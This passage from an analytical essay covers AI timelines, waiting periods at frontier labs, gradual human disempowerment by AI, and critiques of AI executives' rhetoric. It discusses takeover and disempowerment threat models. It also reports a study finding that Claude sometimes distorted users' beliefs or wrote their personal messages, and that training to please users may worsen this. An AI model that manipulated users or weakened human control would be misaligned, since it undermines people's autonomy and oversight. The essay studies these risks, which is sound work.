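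Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland reported that, in the AI Futures Project's model, six weeks would change when dangerous capabilities arrive by a median of only two to three days, which the group thought was slightly too low. Both claims can be true, because a company that starts pretraining six weeks late may well lose customers to a rival, but its researchers, and the AI that helps them, can keep working and use what they learn when training starts.

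Anthropic made a second promise that may matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei called this an experiment, and he wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the idea through the AI Futures Project's model as well. The estimates for waiting periods assume that labs keep applying them as AI speeds up:

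| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| A 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| A wait of 60 days or more | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

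Waiting periods add so little time because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 126 days are only about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The figures all come from one model of how AI progress might accelerate, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. But they would have to be too low by a factor of three for a 60-day wait to give Amodei even one extra year.

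By the same logic, OpenAI's 11 days may have slowed its progress more than Anthropic's six weeks will. If OpenAI really stopped all research with its best models, it could have lost most of that time, though its staff could still work with older models.

Anthropic itself decided to delay, and only its board could have reversed the decision. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking such a public promise would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it. By then Anthropic's outside evaluators had also started work, and they should be able to see whether a large training run has begun.

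## Would people keep their influence once their work was not needed?

Most people could also lose their influence without a coup or any broken law. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and others, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they have always needed people to run. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideas need people to pass them on. If AI can do all this better and more cheaply, organisations that rely on AI will tend to outcompete those that rely on people. People's influence could then fade even if no AI disobeyed an order. The paper argues that this loss could become permanent and that nobody has a concrete plan for stopping it.

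Kulveit and his co-authors based their argument on how institutions have depended on people so far, not on an experiment. Their paper can show that people might lose influence this way, but not how likely that is or how long it would take.

### How influence could fade

People have influence in the economy through their work and what they buy. A nurse who can easily find another job can demand better shifts, and shoppers who dislike a supermarket can put it out of business. In their 2025 essay series The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a closely related argument and add that much of the economy might eventually do without human customers. A mine could sell metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to a data-centre builder, which sells computing to the mine. Output would grow, but it would include no food or housing for people.

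Competition could push the economy this way without anyone choosing it. Suppose two investment funds start out the same size and both earn 20 percent a year. One pays a quarter of its earnings to ordinary people and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 15 percent a year, while the other reinvests everything. After 30 years, the fund that pays people holds 22 percent of the two funds' combined wealth, down from half. But it has grown 66-fold, so the people it pays are much richer, even though they have less say in where the economy is going.

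*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on the ways AI could destroy or disempower humanity, allows that people could be prosperous and still powerless. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI does not by itself make people disempowered, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. For example, shareholders who let a manager run their company still have influence as long as they can dismiss her.

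Governments have needed people to fight as well as to pay taxes. Drago and Laine cite research on how ancient weapons changed who mattered to a ruler. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers had it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, so rulers came to need large infantry armies. Power became less centralised, and economic inequality fell. A drone army with a handful of operators could reverse that change.

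Inside a government, people's loss of influence might look like ordinary efficiency. Kulveit and his co-authors expect politicians to keep making the formal decisions while relying on AI to suggest laws, write them and explain existing ones. For example, legislators might receive a 3,000-page AI-drafted tax bill and ask AI to summarise it. They could still vote against the bill, but they might no longer understand what difference rejecting it would make.

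The argument about culture is less familiar. Until now, an idea that stopped its followers from working or having children has tended to die out with them. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that practised celibacy, had several thousand members in the 19th century and have almost none today. If AI writes much of what people read and keeps many of them company, an idea could spread without keeping anyone alive or productive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes mostly critical of the paper, calls this a great point.

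The notes give a less worrying account of where this leads. AI may supply most of the culture, but people will still choose what to watch and read, and they can see who is doing well. If one family spends every evening with flattering chatbots and falls apart, its neighbours will probably not copy it. This answer is reasonable as long as people's tastes stay independent of what AI supplies. Kulveit objects, in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, that such economic answers ignore where people's preferences come from. Somebody who grew up with an AI companion, for example, may not think the family is doing badly.

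Losing influence in one of these systems would make it harder to defend the others. If wages fell, for example, people could vote for higher taxes on AI companies. But a government that got most of its revenue from those companies might fear driving them abroad, and the companies could pay for much of the media that covered the tax. Amodei thought he saw an early form of this in January 2026. He wrote that AI data centres already made up a substantial share of US economic growth, which tied the government's political interests to the financial interests of large technology companies. He blamed this for the companies' reluctance to criticise the government and for the government's "extreme anti-regulatory policies on AI".

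### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine focus on incentives. A government that lives on taxes from workers has a selfish reason to build schools, roads and honest courts, because they make workers more productive, and a company that needs skilled staff has a selfish reason to treat them well. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to lose these reasons to invest in people when their income comes from AI instead, which they call the "intelligence curse".

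They compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than countries with more varied economies. A state that lives on income from these resources, called a rentier state, needs enough workers and roads to get the oil to port, but it can neglect everyone else and still be rich.

Their own examples show that this doesn't always happen. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year, and each was ruled by an autocrat who had held power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small entourage kept most of the money. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, therefore overstates the comparison by listing Oman and Saudi Arabia among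 states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

Drago and Laine take their explanation from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion when he came to power in 1970. On this explanation, a ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still look after them if he fears them. Drago and Laine don't expect that fear to protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, since surveillance could detect a revolt early and drones could defeat it. They also point out that a ruler who shares money out of fear can stop once he is no longer afraid.

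Norway is the best example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its government puts its oil money into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and one study cited by Drago and Laine found that fairly strong democracies avoided the political damage oil did elsewhere. This is encouraging for other rich democracies, which would also face AI with working institutions.

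But Norway's economy still needs people, so it doesn't show what would happen if that changed. Oil provides only about 30 percent of the government's revenue, and Norwegians still teach the children, staff the ministries and serve in the army. They could bring the country to a halt if they all stopped working. Citizens of every democracy so far have had that leverage.

The comparison with oil is also weak in places. The economist Paul Krugman calls the resource curse a "familiar though controversial proposition". Cause and effect may partly run the other way, since a country may depend on oil because its courts are too corrupt for any other industry to survive. An oil field can also produce income for decades, while an AI model is out of date within a year or so, and the price of what it can do falls rapidly. If AI companies have to keep competing on price, their customers will get much of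 the value, and governments may have less easy revenue to rely on.

Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil in other ways. Oil runs out, so even a dictator has some reason to educate people for the day it does, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states also need human soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace. These are the stronger points, because they hold even if nobody makes an easy fortune from AI. A government funded entirely by ordinary, competitive businesses would still have less reason to fund schools if those businesses employed no one. Drago and Laine accept the objection that parents will always want human teachers, but for this reason they doubt that anyone with money will have a reason to pay for the school.

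### A payment that someone else can stop

A basic income and Altman's compute budget could both make people comfortable, but they wouldn't replace the bargaining power of a job. An employer who stops paying wages soon loses its workers, but a government that stops paying a basic income saves money. If it doesn't need the recipients for anything, the main risk it faces is that they will vote it out.

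Alaska shows how this can go even in a democracy. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on its oil revenue. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, but the legislature wouldn't pay for it. The dividend survived, but its size depends on a yearly political fight, which would be much more frightening for people who had no other income.

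A compute budget would be even easier to reduce. A provider could quietly supply an older model, or change what the AI refuses to do, while keeping everyone's allowance the same. Shares in AI companies would be safer, since a person can own and sell them, but owners would still rely on courts and police to protect their property.

Drago and Laine add that countries compete. A country that taxed AI heavily to pay a generous basic income might fall behind one that let its AI companies reinvest the money. Its voters might then agree to smaller and smaller payments without anyone forcing them to.

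Altman conceded part of this in *Three Observations* (2025). He warned that the balance between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and wrote that technology doesn't seem to produce equality by itself. He also feared that authoritarian governments would use AI to control people through mass surveillance. His answer was to put more AI in individuals' hands, but he didn't explain how people would defend a compute budget if a government or company wanted to take it back.

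Amodei wrote in January 2026 that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. If people lose that leverage, he thought, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working". He said he shared this concern and worried that it was "already starting to happen". To show how concentrated wealth had become, he compared Elon Musk's fortune of roughly $700 billion with John D. Rockefeller's, which was about 2 percent of US GDP, equivalent to about $600 billion in early 2026. He thought powerful AI could create personal fortunes of several trillion dollars.

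He wanted AI companies to argue for good policies whichever party was in power, and governments to tax concentrated wealth. He also wrote that the people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". Chief executives rarely volunteer this, but relying on powerful people to give up their power means depending on their generosity, which is the problem he had just described. Taxes are a better remedy because they don't require generosity, as long as voters can still make a government collect them.

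### Could voters act in time?

Voters have plenty of leverage now, and if it fades over years, they can use it before it goes. They could write a right to income into constitutions, give every citizen shares that nobody can confiscate, or require human command of the army. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, similarly argues that much of the remedy for disempowerment will be political, because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

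Pensioners can't pressure governments by striking, but most rich democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. People can also keep privileges long after losing the power to defend them. Britain's royal family, for example, stopped governing generations ago but still lives in palaces.

Russia's royal family did much worse, though. Pensioners also live among people whose work the government needs, such as soldiers, tax collectors and nurses, who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. A whole population living on pensions would have no such allies, unless the AI systems running the state respected the vote.

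Mowshowitz is sympathetic to Kulveit's argument, but in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he doubts that people get their political representation by paying taxes. He mentions Mitt Romney's complaint, as a presidential candidate in 2012, about the 47 percent of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks that ordinary people already have little influence, and that it comes from what they could do if the powerful ignored them, including refusing to work. If he is right, taxing AI instead of wages wouldn't end democracy by itself, but replacing workers with AI would be much more dangerous.

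*Position* therefore proposes passing its tax before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Drago and Laine doubt that new laws and institutions would be stable by themselves, because people might lose their share of income while still trying to pass the reforms. They also want technology that keeps people economically useful well after AGI. That would preserve people's leverage directly, but it is hard to see how it could last if AI became better than people at everything, including the work this technology helped them do.

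The case for acting early seems strong even if you doubt the rest of the argument, because a country that gives its citizens shares in AI companies loses little if AI never makes human labour unnecessary. The difficulty is political, since voters rarely demand protection from a loss they haven't felt yet.

### Could AI speak for people?

If engineers solve alignment, everyone could also have something no earlier generation had, an AI that tells them the truth, understands politics and represents their interests. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* relies heavily on this possibility. People might not notice an AI takeover until it was too late to resist, but gradual disempowerment would give them years to notice what was going wrong, and AI could help them fix it.

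The notes also question the economic part of the argument. People may stop earning wages, but someone will still own the companies, and if AI systems can't own property, all the income will go to human owners. If AI systems earn money, a government can tax it at more than 50 percent and give the proceeds to people. It is even harder to imagine the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies losing control by accident, because there are only a few dozen of them and they would have superintelligent advisers and strong reason to stop competing before competition ruined them.

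The notes conclude that gradual disempowerment would most likely leave a small group of owners and officials in charge. Their author guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite good alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI. This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but the notes accept that most people could lose their influence through gradual disempowerment.

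Kulveit agrees that AI representatives would help somewhat, but he expects companies and governments to have better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces more expensive lawyers, but those lawyers are human and she can sometimes outsmart them. If in a future case she has a cheap model and the company can afford to run the best one for a thousand times as long, she will probably lose. The company's AI systems could also share information and pursue one goal, while the representatives of a million citizens would pursue slightly different goals.

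A reader of Kulveit's essay proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative and have the representatives debate in a kind of giant parliament. This would remove the advantage of being rich, at least inside the parliament. But the government would run the system, and it would have to stop companies and wealthy people from using stronger AI outside it. Kulveit also ends up wanting something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. He is probably right, but people would then depend on an institution that, according to his own paper, might stop serving them.

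David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, says that personal AI representatives won't necessarily be able to solve important collective-action problems in people's favour. For example, two rival countries might both prefer to keep human officers in command, but each might replace them with AI for fear of losing a war to a faster enemy. Even if perfectly loyal and honest AI advisers explained this to both governments, neither could safely keep human officers unless the other did too. They would need an agreement that each could check. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is fairly optimistic about such agreements because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly.

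Another question in the notes is whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might run a health service far better than they do. Refusing its help could lead to deaths. I think this is right about many decisions, including most of those that people already leave to experts. But people sometimes change their minds about what they want a health service to do, and they can act on that only if they can still overrule whoever runs it.

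### Slow change and resistance

Other critics doubt that AI will make people unnecessary any time soon. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, with a growing share of people's work being to control AI.

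If they are right, people will keep their leverage because controlling AI will require their work. A strike by the people who supervise a hospital's AI could be as effective as a nurses' strike is now. Events in 2026 partly support this view, since AI improved very quickly while the economy hardly changed.

Amodei answers that slow adoption only delays the change. He thinks companies are adopting AI faster than any previous technology, and that start-ups with few employees will replace older firms that are slow to change. He may be overestimating the speed, since he expected AI to write nearly all code sooner than it did. But his point about start-ups is a good one, because a company that never reorganises can still lose its market to a rival.

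The two sides also disagree about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, and their scenario doesn't include it. They also chose not to look beyond that scenario because, they argue, people will be better able to prepare for the next stage once the scenario has arrived. Their essay gives good reason to expect people to keep their influence for a long time, but it doesn't explain how they would keep it if AI could eventually supervise itself better than people could.

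Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios from a social scientist's point of view. In his view, Kulveit and others describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow it down. People in these scenarios watch themselves lose power and hardly resist. Jedlička thinks it far more likely that they would organise and that some would riot.

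Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers, known as Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička says the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He also expects countries to respond differently, with the European Union protecting workers more than the United States does, which would make disempowerment less likely to happen everywhere at once.

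He thinks the gradual disempowerment scenarios leave out too much of how societies work to be likely as they stand, but he grants that some paths could still end in something similar. A society might follow the gradual path for years before unrest suddenly broke out.

His examples also suggest a limit to resistance, which has worked best when the people resisting could withhold something valuable. The Luddites lost, and the writers won protections on AI at a time when the studios needed them to write scripts. Kulveit and his co-authors expect people to lose that power, so much depends on whether people rebel while the economy still needs them. Jedlička gives good reasons to think they might, since anger about AI could spread well before AI had taken most jobs.

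### What the evidence showed by late 2026

In the United States, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026).

The figure is consistent with workers losing economic power, but it doesn't show that AI is the reason. Labour's share began drifting down in about 1970, long before the AI boom. The boom can also lower the share without replacing any workers. If a chipmaker's profits soar, total income rises faster than pay. Gross income also includes the value that equipment loses as it wears out, so a country that buys a lot of short-lived chips will record a lower labour share.

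Workers don't necessarily get poorer when labour's share of income falls. If pay starts at half of total income and grows by 3 percent in a year while total income grows by 5 percent, labour's share falls to about 49 percent even though workers earn more. Labour's share leaves out self-employed people's earnings and includes chief executives' salaries, so it is a rough guide to how ordinary people are doing. It doesn't measure political influence, and an American's vote counted for as much in 2026 as it did when labour's share was higher.

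*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which Duvenaud co-wrote, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting individual users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. In some cases, Claude wrote an entire personal message that the user seemed to send word for word. Users tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly than others, so training AI to please people may make the problem worse.

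A person who lets Claude write a message to her husband hasn't lost any influence over the government, but the study connects the two problems through competition. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI that works alone. If those teams do better work but express values their human members don't really hold, more and more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. The study didn't measure whether this was happening.

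Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. If rich countries came to depend on taxes from AI companies as oil states depend on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. But a country that successfully taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income would have the same kind of revenue. Telling the two apart would also require knowing who received the money and whether they could still vote out a government that stopped paying it.

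## Do the visions predict the future or claim authority over it?

People are less likely to use the influence they still have if they think everything has already been decided. Several critics argue that Altman and Amodei write about AGI as if it were inevitable and their own companies were the obvious ones to build it. Whether a forecast comes true doesn't show who had the right to decide, so the two questions need different evidence.

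### Four moves in two essays

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published a few weeks later. It treats both as examples of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared picture of a desirable future that an institution promotes in public. Scholars developed the idea by studying governments. Amodei compared his own plan for a coalition of democracies to one of Barkett's examples, the Atoms for Peace programme. Unlike the governments that promote such pictures, OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to answer to voters.

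Barkett finds four rhetorical moves in both essays. Each writer begins by denying that he is a prophet, then acts as one. Amodei says he is often put off by AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Altman's disclaimer is a single sentence admitting that AI "will not be an entirely positive story".

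Both men also present AGI as history's next step. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an Intelligence Age, along a path "paved with compute, energy, and human will". He sums up decades of research, rivalry and investment as "deep learning worked". Amodei gives a moral version, writing that democracy and the rule of law are where humanity "was already headed" and that AI can get it there faster.

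When the lab heads admit a risk, they turn it into a reason for optimism. Altman concedes that jobs will change, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Barkett counts only one general concession to risk in Altman's essay, but heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports another warning, that if AI stays scarce, wars could break out and AI could become a tool for the rich. This warning supports Barkett's point better than the lamplighter example does, because the remedy for scarcity is more chips and energy, which makes the warning an argument for expanding Altman's business.

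Finally, both men imply that their companies are indispensable. Neither mentions revenue, investors or competitors, and Anthropic's name appears only twice in Amodei's essay. They sometimes use "we" to mean humanity in one sentence and their company in the next. Because the cures they describe depend on AI, anyone who wants to slow down the companies building it seems to be prolonging disease.

Barkett is more convincing about what the essays leave out than about the disclaimers. Barkett accepts that Amodei could simply be hedging before a bold claim, as careful writers often do, but argues that a real hedge would narrow the claims that follow and Amodei's doesn't. Yet Amodei did narrow his claims. He described five limits on what intelligence can achieve, and he saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy. Barkett answers that the limits mainly make the optimism look carefully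 reasoned. If including limits just makes hype more persuasive, it is hard to see what Amodei could have written to avoid the criticism.

Barkett's most ambitious claim is that the likeness between the essays must come partly from the position the two companies share, because competitors normally want to sound different. Two essays can't establish this, especially since Amodei used to work at OpenAI and both men were writing for the general public in the same few weeks. Barkett also allows that imitation may explain some of the likeness. It would help to compare the two men with someone in a different position, such as Hassabis, who works inside a much larger company.

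### Scoring fourteen texts

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, used a larger sample and found much more variety. The doctrine is excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems, such as the belief that AI tutors can fix unequal schools. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 executives and investors with great power over AI, then chose two texts each from the seven who had written most about its effects on society. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025. Hassabis was on the list but had published nothing long enough to qualify.

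Pérez-Urbina labelled the texts sentence by sentence. A sentence promising that technology will bring prosperity to all mankind, for example, gets one label for treating technology as the driver of progress and another for predicting a utopia. Other labels mark sentences that contradict the doctrine, admit a risk or propose a solution that isn't technological. Each label is worth one or two points, and Pérez-Urbina calculated the points per thousand words and combined them into two measures:

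- **Adherence** is the points for the doctrine minus the points against it.
- **Balance** is the smaller of those two numbers divided by their sum. It runs from 0, for a completely one-sided text, to 0.5, for an even one.

A text with 30 points for the doctrine and 10 against would therefore have an adherence of 20 and a balance of 0.25. Pérez-Urbina gives figures for Altman but describes Amodei's results in words:

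| Text | Adherence | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, *Who will control the future of AI?* (July 2024) | 9.51 | 0.30 |
| Altman, *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) | 55.15 | 0.09 |
| Amodei, remarks on Anthropic's safety policy (November 2023) | Very strongly negative | Low |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) | "Benign Techno-Optimism" | "Benign Techno-Optimism" |
| Average of all 14 texts | 13.37 | 0.24 |

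Adherence scores ranged from about −23 to 55. *The Intelligence Age* scored highest, and Amodei's 2023 remarks were an outlier on the critical side. Pérez-Urbina concluded that the executives are not a uniform group. "Benign Techno-Optimism" means high hopes for technology, tempered by doubts that it drives progress by itself and by proposals that don't rely on technology.

Barkett found the same structure in two essays that Pérez-Urbina put in different categories. Both can be right, because Barkett asked whether a move appears, while Pérez-Urbina counted how often it does. Two writers may both end optimistically, but readers will learn much more about risk from the one who gives it several pages than from the one who gives it a sentence.

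Altman was roughly as critical of the doctrine in his July article as in his September essay, but far more enthusiastic about it in September. Pérez-Urbina doesn't spell this out, but working backwards from the two measures gives the July article about 17 points for the doctrine and 7 against, and the September essay about 61 for and 6 against. The article was an opinion piece for the Washington Post and the essay was a post on his own website, so he may have been adapting to his readers. Pérez-Urbina warns against treating such differences as a change of mind.

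The decimals make the scores look more exact than they are. Pérez-Urbina calls them heuristics, and both the labels and their weights are one researcher's judgement. Some of those choices are questionable. An executive who rebuts a criticism gets a point for the doctrine even if the criticism was wrong, and one who proposes a technical solution gets two points even if the problem is technical, such as how to stop thieves from copying a model. Dividing by length also favours long essays, because background detail lowers the score even though the promises remain. Balance avoids this problem because length cancels out.

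Another result doesn't depend on the weights. In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer admitted a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a solution that fit the doctrine. The exception was a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who admitted no risks. This supports Barkett's claim about how leaders handle risk, with evidence from seven writers instead of two. But most people who raise a problem in an essay go on to say what they would do about it, so the pattern isn't sinister in itself.

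Both researchers acknowledge that they did not test how the essays affect readers, so their studies can show how Altman and Amodei tried to persuade people but not whether they succeeded. At least some readers of Altman's next major essay accused him of hype.

### Do the moves fit *The Gentle Singularity*?

That essay, from June 2025, makes a useful test, because Barkett studied only texts from 2024.

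Altman's essay best fits the idea of AGI as history's next step. He describes progress as a "long arc" and "one smooth curve", and he opens by announcing that "the takeoff has started", which seems to leave readers no chance to object to it.

His treatment of risk mostly fits too. He mentions "whole classes of jobs going away", "but on the other hand", he says in the same sentence, the world will be much richer. Alignment is an exception because the rest of his plan has to wait until somebody has solved it. By Barkett's own standard, it is therefore a risk that limits what follows.

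The claim to be indispensable fits Altman only in part. He names OpenAI openly and credits "the whole industry", so he leaves little to imply, and he doesn't want any one company to hold too much of the superintelligence. But he still uses "we" loosely. He writes that nobody knows how far beyond human intelligence "we can go", and that "we are about to find out", though most people will find out without any control over where the technology goes.

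Altman hardly disclaims the role of prophet. The nearest he comes is to admit that his prediction of "intelligence too cheap to meter" may sound crazy. He then makes the prediction bolder by saying that a description of 2025 would probably have sounded crazier in 2020. Even the 2024 passage that Barkett cites as Altman's disclaimer was really an admission of risk, so disclaiming the role may simply be a habit of Amodei's.

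Two of the four moves therefore fit, one partly fits and one doesn't. This is a single essay, and another reader might score it differently. But if running a frontier lab compels people to write this way, we would expect Altman to have kept all four moves, since his position had hardly changed in nine months. Amodei has also moved away from the pattern. In January 2026 he wrote mainly about dangers and included AI companies among the actors who might abuse AI. The more modest claim that both men tend to treat the arrival of very powerful AI as more or less settled still holds.

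### What talk of inevitability does

*Artificial Power*, a report by Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) for the research group AI Now, explains why that habit might matter politically. It argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people aren't set up to solve climate change together. On this reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving it, so the world should build more data centres. Anyone who accepts this can excuse almost any present harm, because AGI will supposedly make up for it later.

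The AI Now Institute adds that governments can use the race as an excuse not to regulate the AI that people already live with, on the grounds that another company will build AGI if the first one doesn't. Talk of AGI also changes who counts as an expert. Nurses know a lot about whether a new system helps their patients, but if people expect AGI to transform medicine soon, the nurses' objections can seem too small to matter.

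In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which Noema (2025) published in December, O'Sullivan describes how a forecast can help to fulfil itself, a process the essay calls "the manufacture of inevitability". Investors fund AGI research because AGI seems near, researchers move to where the money is, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. AGI then comes nearer, and people stop asking whether anyone should build it.

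O'Sullivan also notices that the vocabulary has moved from "AI" to "AGI" and then to "superintelligence", as if each were the natural next step. By July 2026, Altman had started looking beyond superintelligence, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that he was thinking about "what is the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade.

Part of this criticism is clearly right. "If we don't build it, someone else will" may be true of each company separately but not of all of them together. The labs' own pauses and delays in 2026 also make it harder to describe the pace of AI as beyond anyone's control. O'Sullivan is less convincing about the dates. The essay argues that forecasts of five to 20 years are near enough to attract investment and far enough away to put off accountability, but Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 could put it off only briefly.

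### Is AGI a myth, or do the companies lack a mandate?

Critics often combine two claims that are better kept separate. The first is that AGI is a myth. Hanna and Bender titled an article "The Myth of AGI", and Lindsay's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) likens the excitement to a prophecy of the end times. The AI Now Institute cited a survey in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also cited scholars who argue that AI can only remix what people have created, and dismissed tests such as FrontierMath because they consist of clear, closed-ended questions.

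The capabilities of 2026 are strong evidence against this claim. Models have since solved open problems as well as closed-ended ones, and a proof that no mathematician had been able to find is not a remix in any useful sense. The survey's result holds up better because the question was about scaling up current approaches, and Hassabis also doubted that scaling would be enough. The complaint that "AGI" is a vague term also still holds, but just as people reach middle age without agreeing on when it begins, AI could reach AGI without an agreed definition.

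The other claim, that a few companies have no mandate to decide how this technology develops, doesn't depend on the first. O'Sullivan says outright that the case for democratic control isn't about whether AGI arrives, and Barkett isn't arguing that Altman and Amodei are wrong about what AGI will mean. The objection gets stronger as AI improves. If AGI were a fantasy, the companies would mostly be wasting money and electricity, but if it is real, they are making decisions for everyone. Critics would therefore do better to rely on this objection than on the argument that AGI is a myth, which gets weaker with every better model.

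Mowshowitz's criticism, for example, doesn't rely on the myth. He takes superintelligence very seriously, and he thanked Altman for publishing *The Gentle Singularity* before objecting that it was "trying to convince us that everything is going to be fine".

The companies' defenders can reply that inventors don't normally need a mandate, since nobody voted on the printing press, for example. Elected American governments, which do have a mandate, have also chosen to encourage the labs. The AI Now Institute complains that the government acted as the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump.

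That is a fair answer to the claim that the companies simply took the decision away from elected officials. But most countries require permission for activities that could seriously endanger other people, such as flying passengers or selling a new drug, and Amodei himself wants an AI regulator modelled on the one for aviation. American voters also can't give permission for people in other countries. People in poor countries appear in both 2024 essays as beneficiaries, as Barkett points out, but they had no part in deciding what the future should look like.

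The critics are vaguer about what should replace the present arrangement. O'Sullivan suggests citizens' assemblies with real authority over uses such as facial recognition, and laws that make developers show a system is safe before they release it. O'Sullivan thinks voters can debate AI without knowing how it works, just as they can debate transport policy without knowing how an engine works. Barkett wants forums where the companies have to argue openly as businesses with their own interests, but concedes that such forums are hard to design when even the developers aren't sure what their systems will be able to do.

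### Early warnings and self-interested forecasts

Altman and Amodei could also say, correctly, that they invited scrutiny by publishing their views early. Critics could quote their essays and forecasters could score the predictions in them. Neither study covered Hassabis, who had written no long essay. A company that built the same systems but published only instruction manuals would be much harder to hold to account.

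Altman also asked for a public conversation about the limits on users and the meaning of collective alignment, but not about whether OpenAI should build superintelligence, or how fast. Scrutiny achieves little unless somebody outside the company can act on it, and few people could overrule the head of a lab.

A forecast can also be right even if the forecaster profits from it. By late 2026, company leaders had turned out to be slightly too optimistic about AI, but most people with less to gain had underestimated it by a wider margin. A surgeon who earns money from operations may still be right that a patient needs one, so the patient should get a second opinion rather than assume the surgeon is wrong.

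A surgeon needs the patient's consent, however good the diagnosis. An individual can't refuse AGI the way a patient can refuse an operation, because AGI would change the job market, the news and the army even for people who never used it. Consent to AGI would have to come from governments or another body that can decide for many people.
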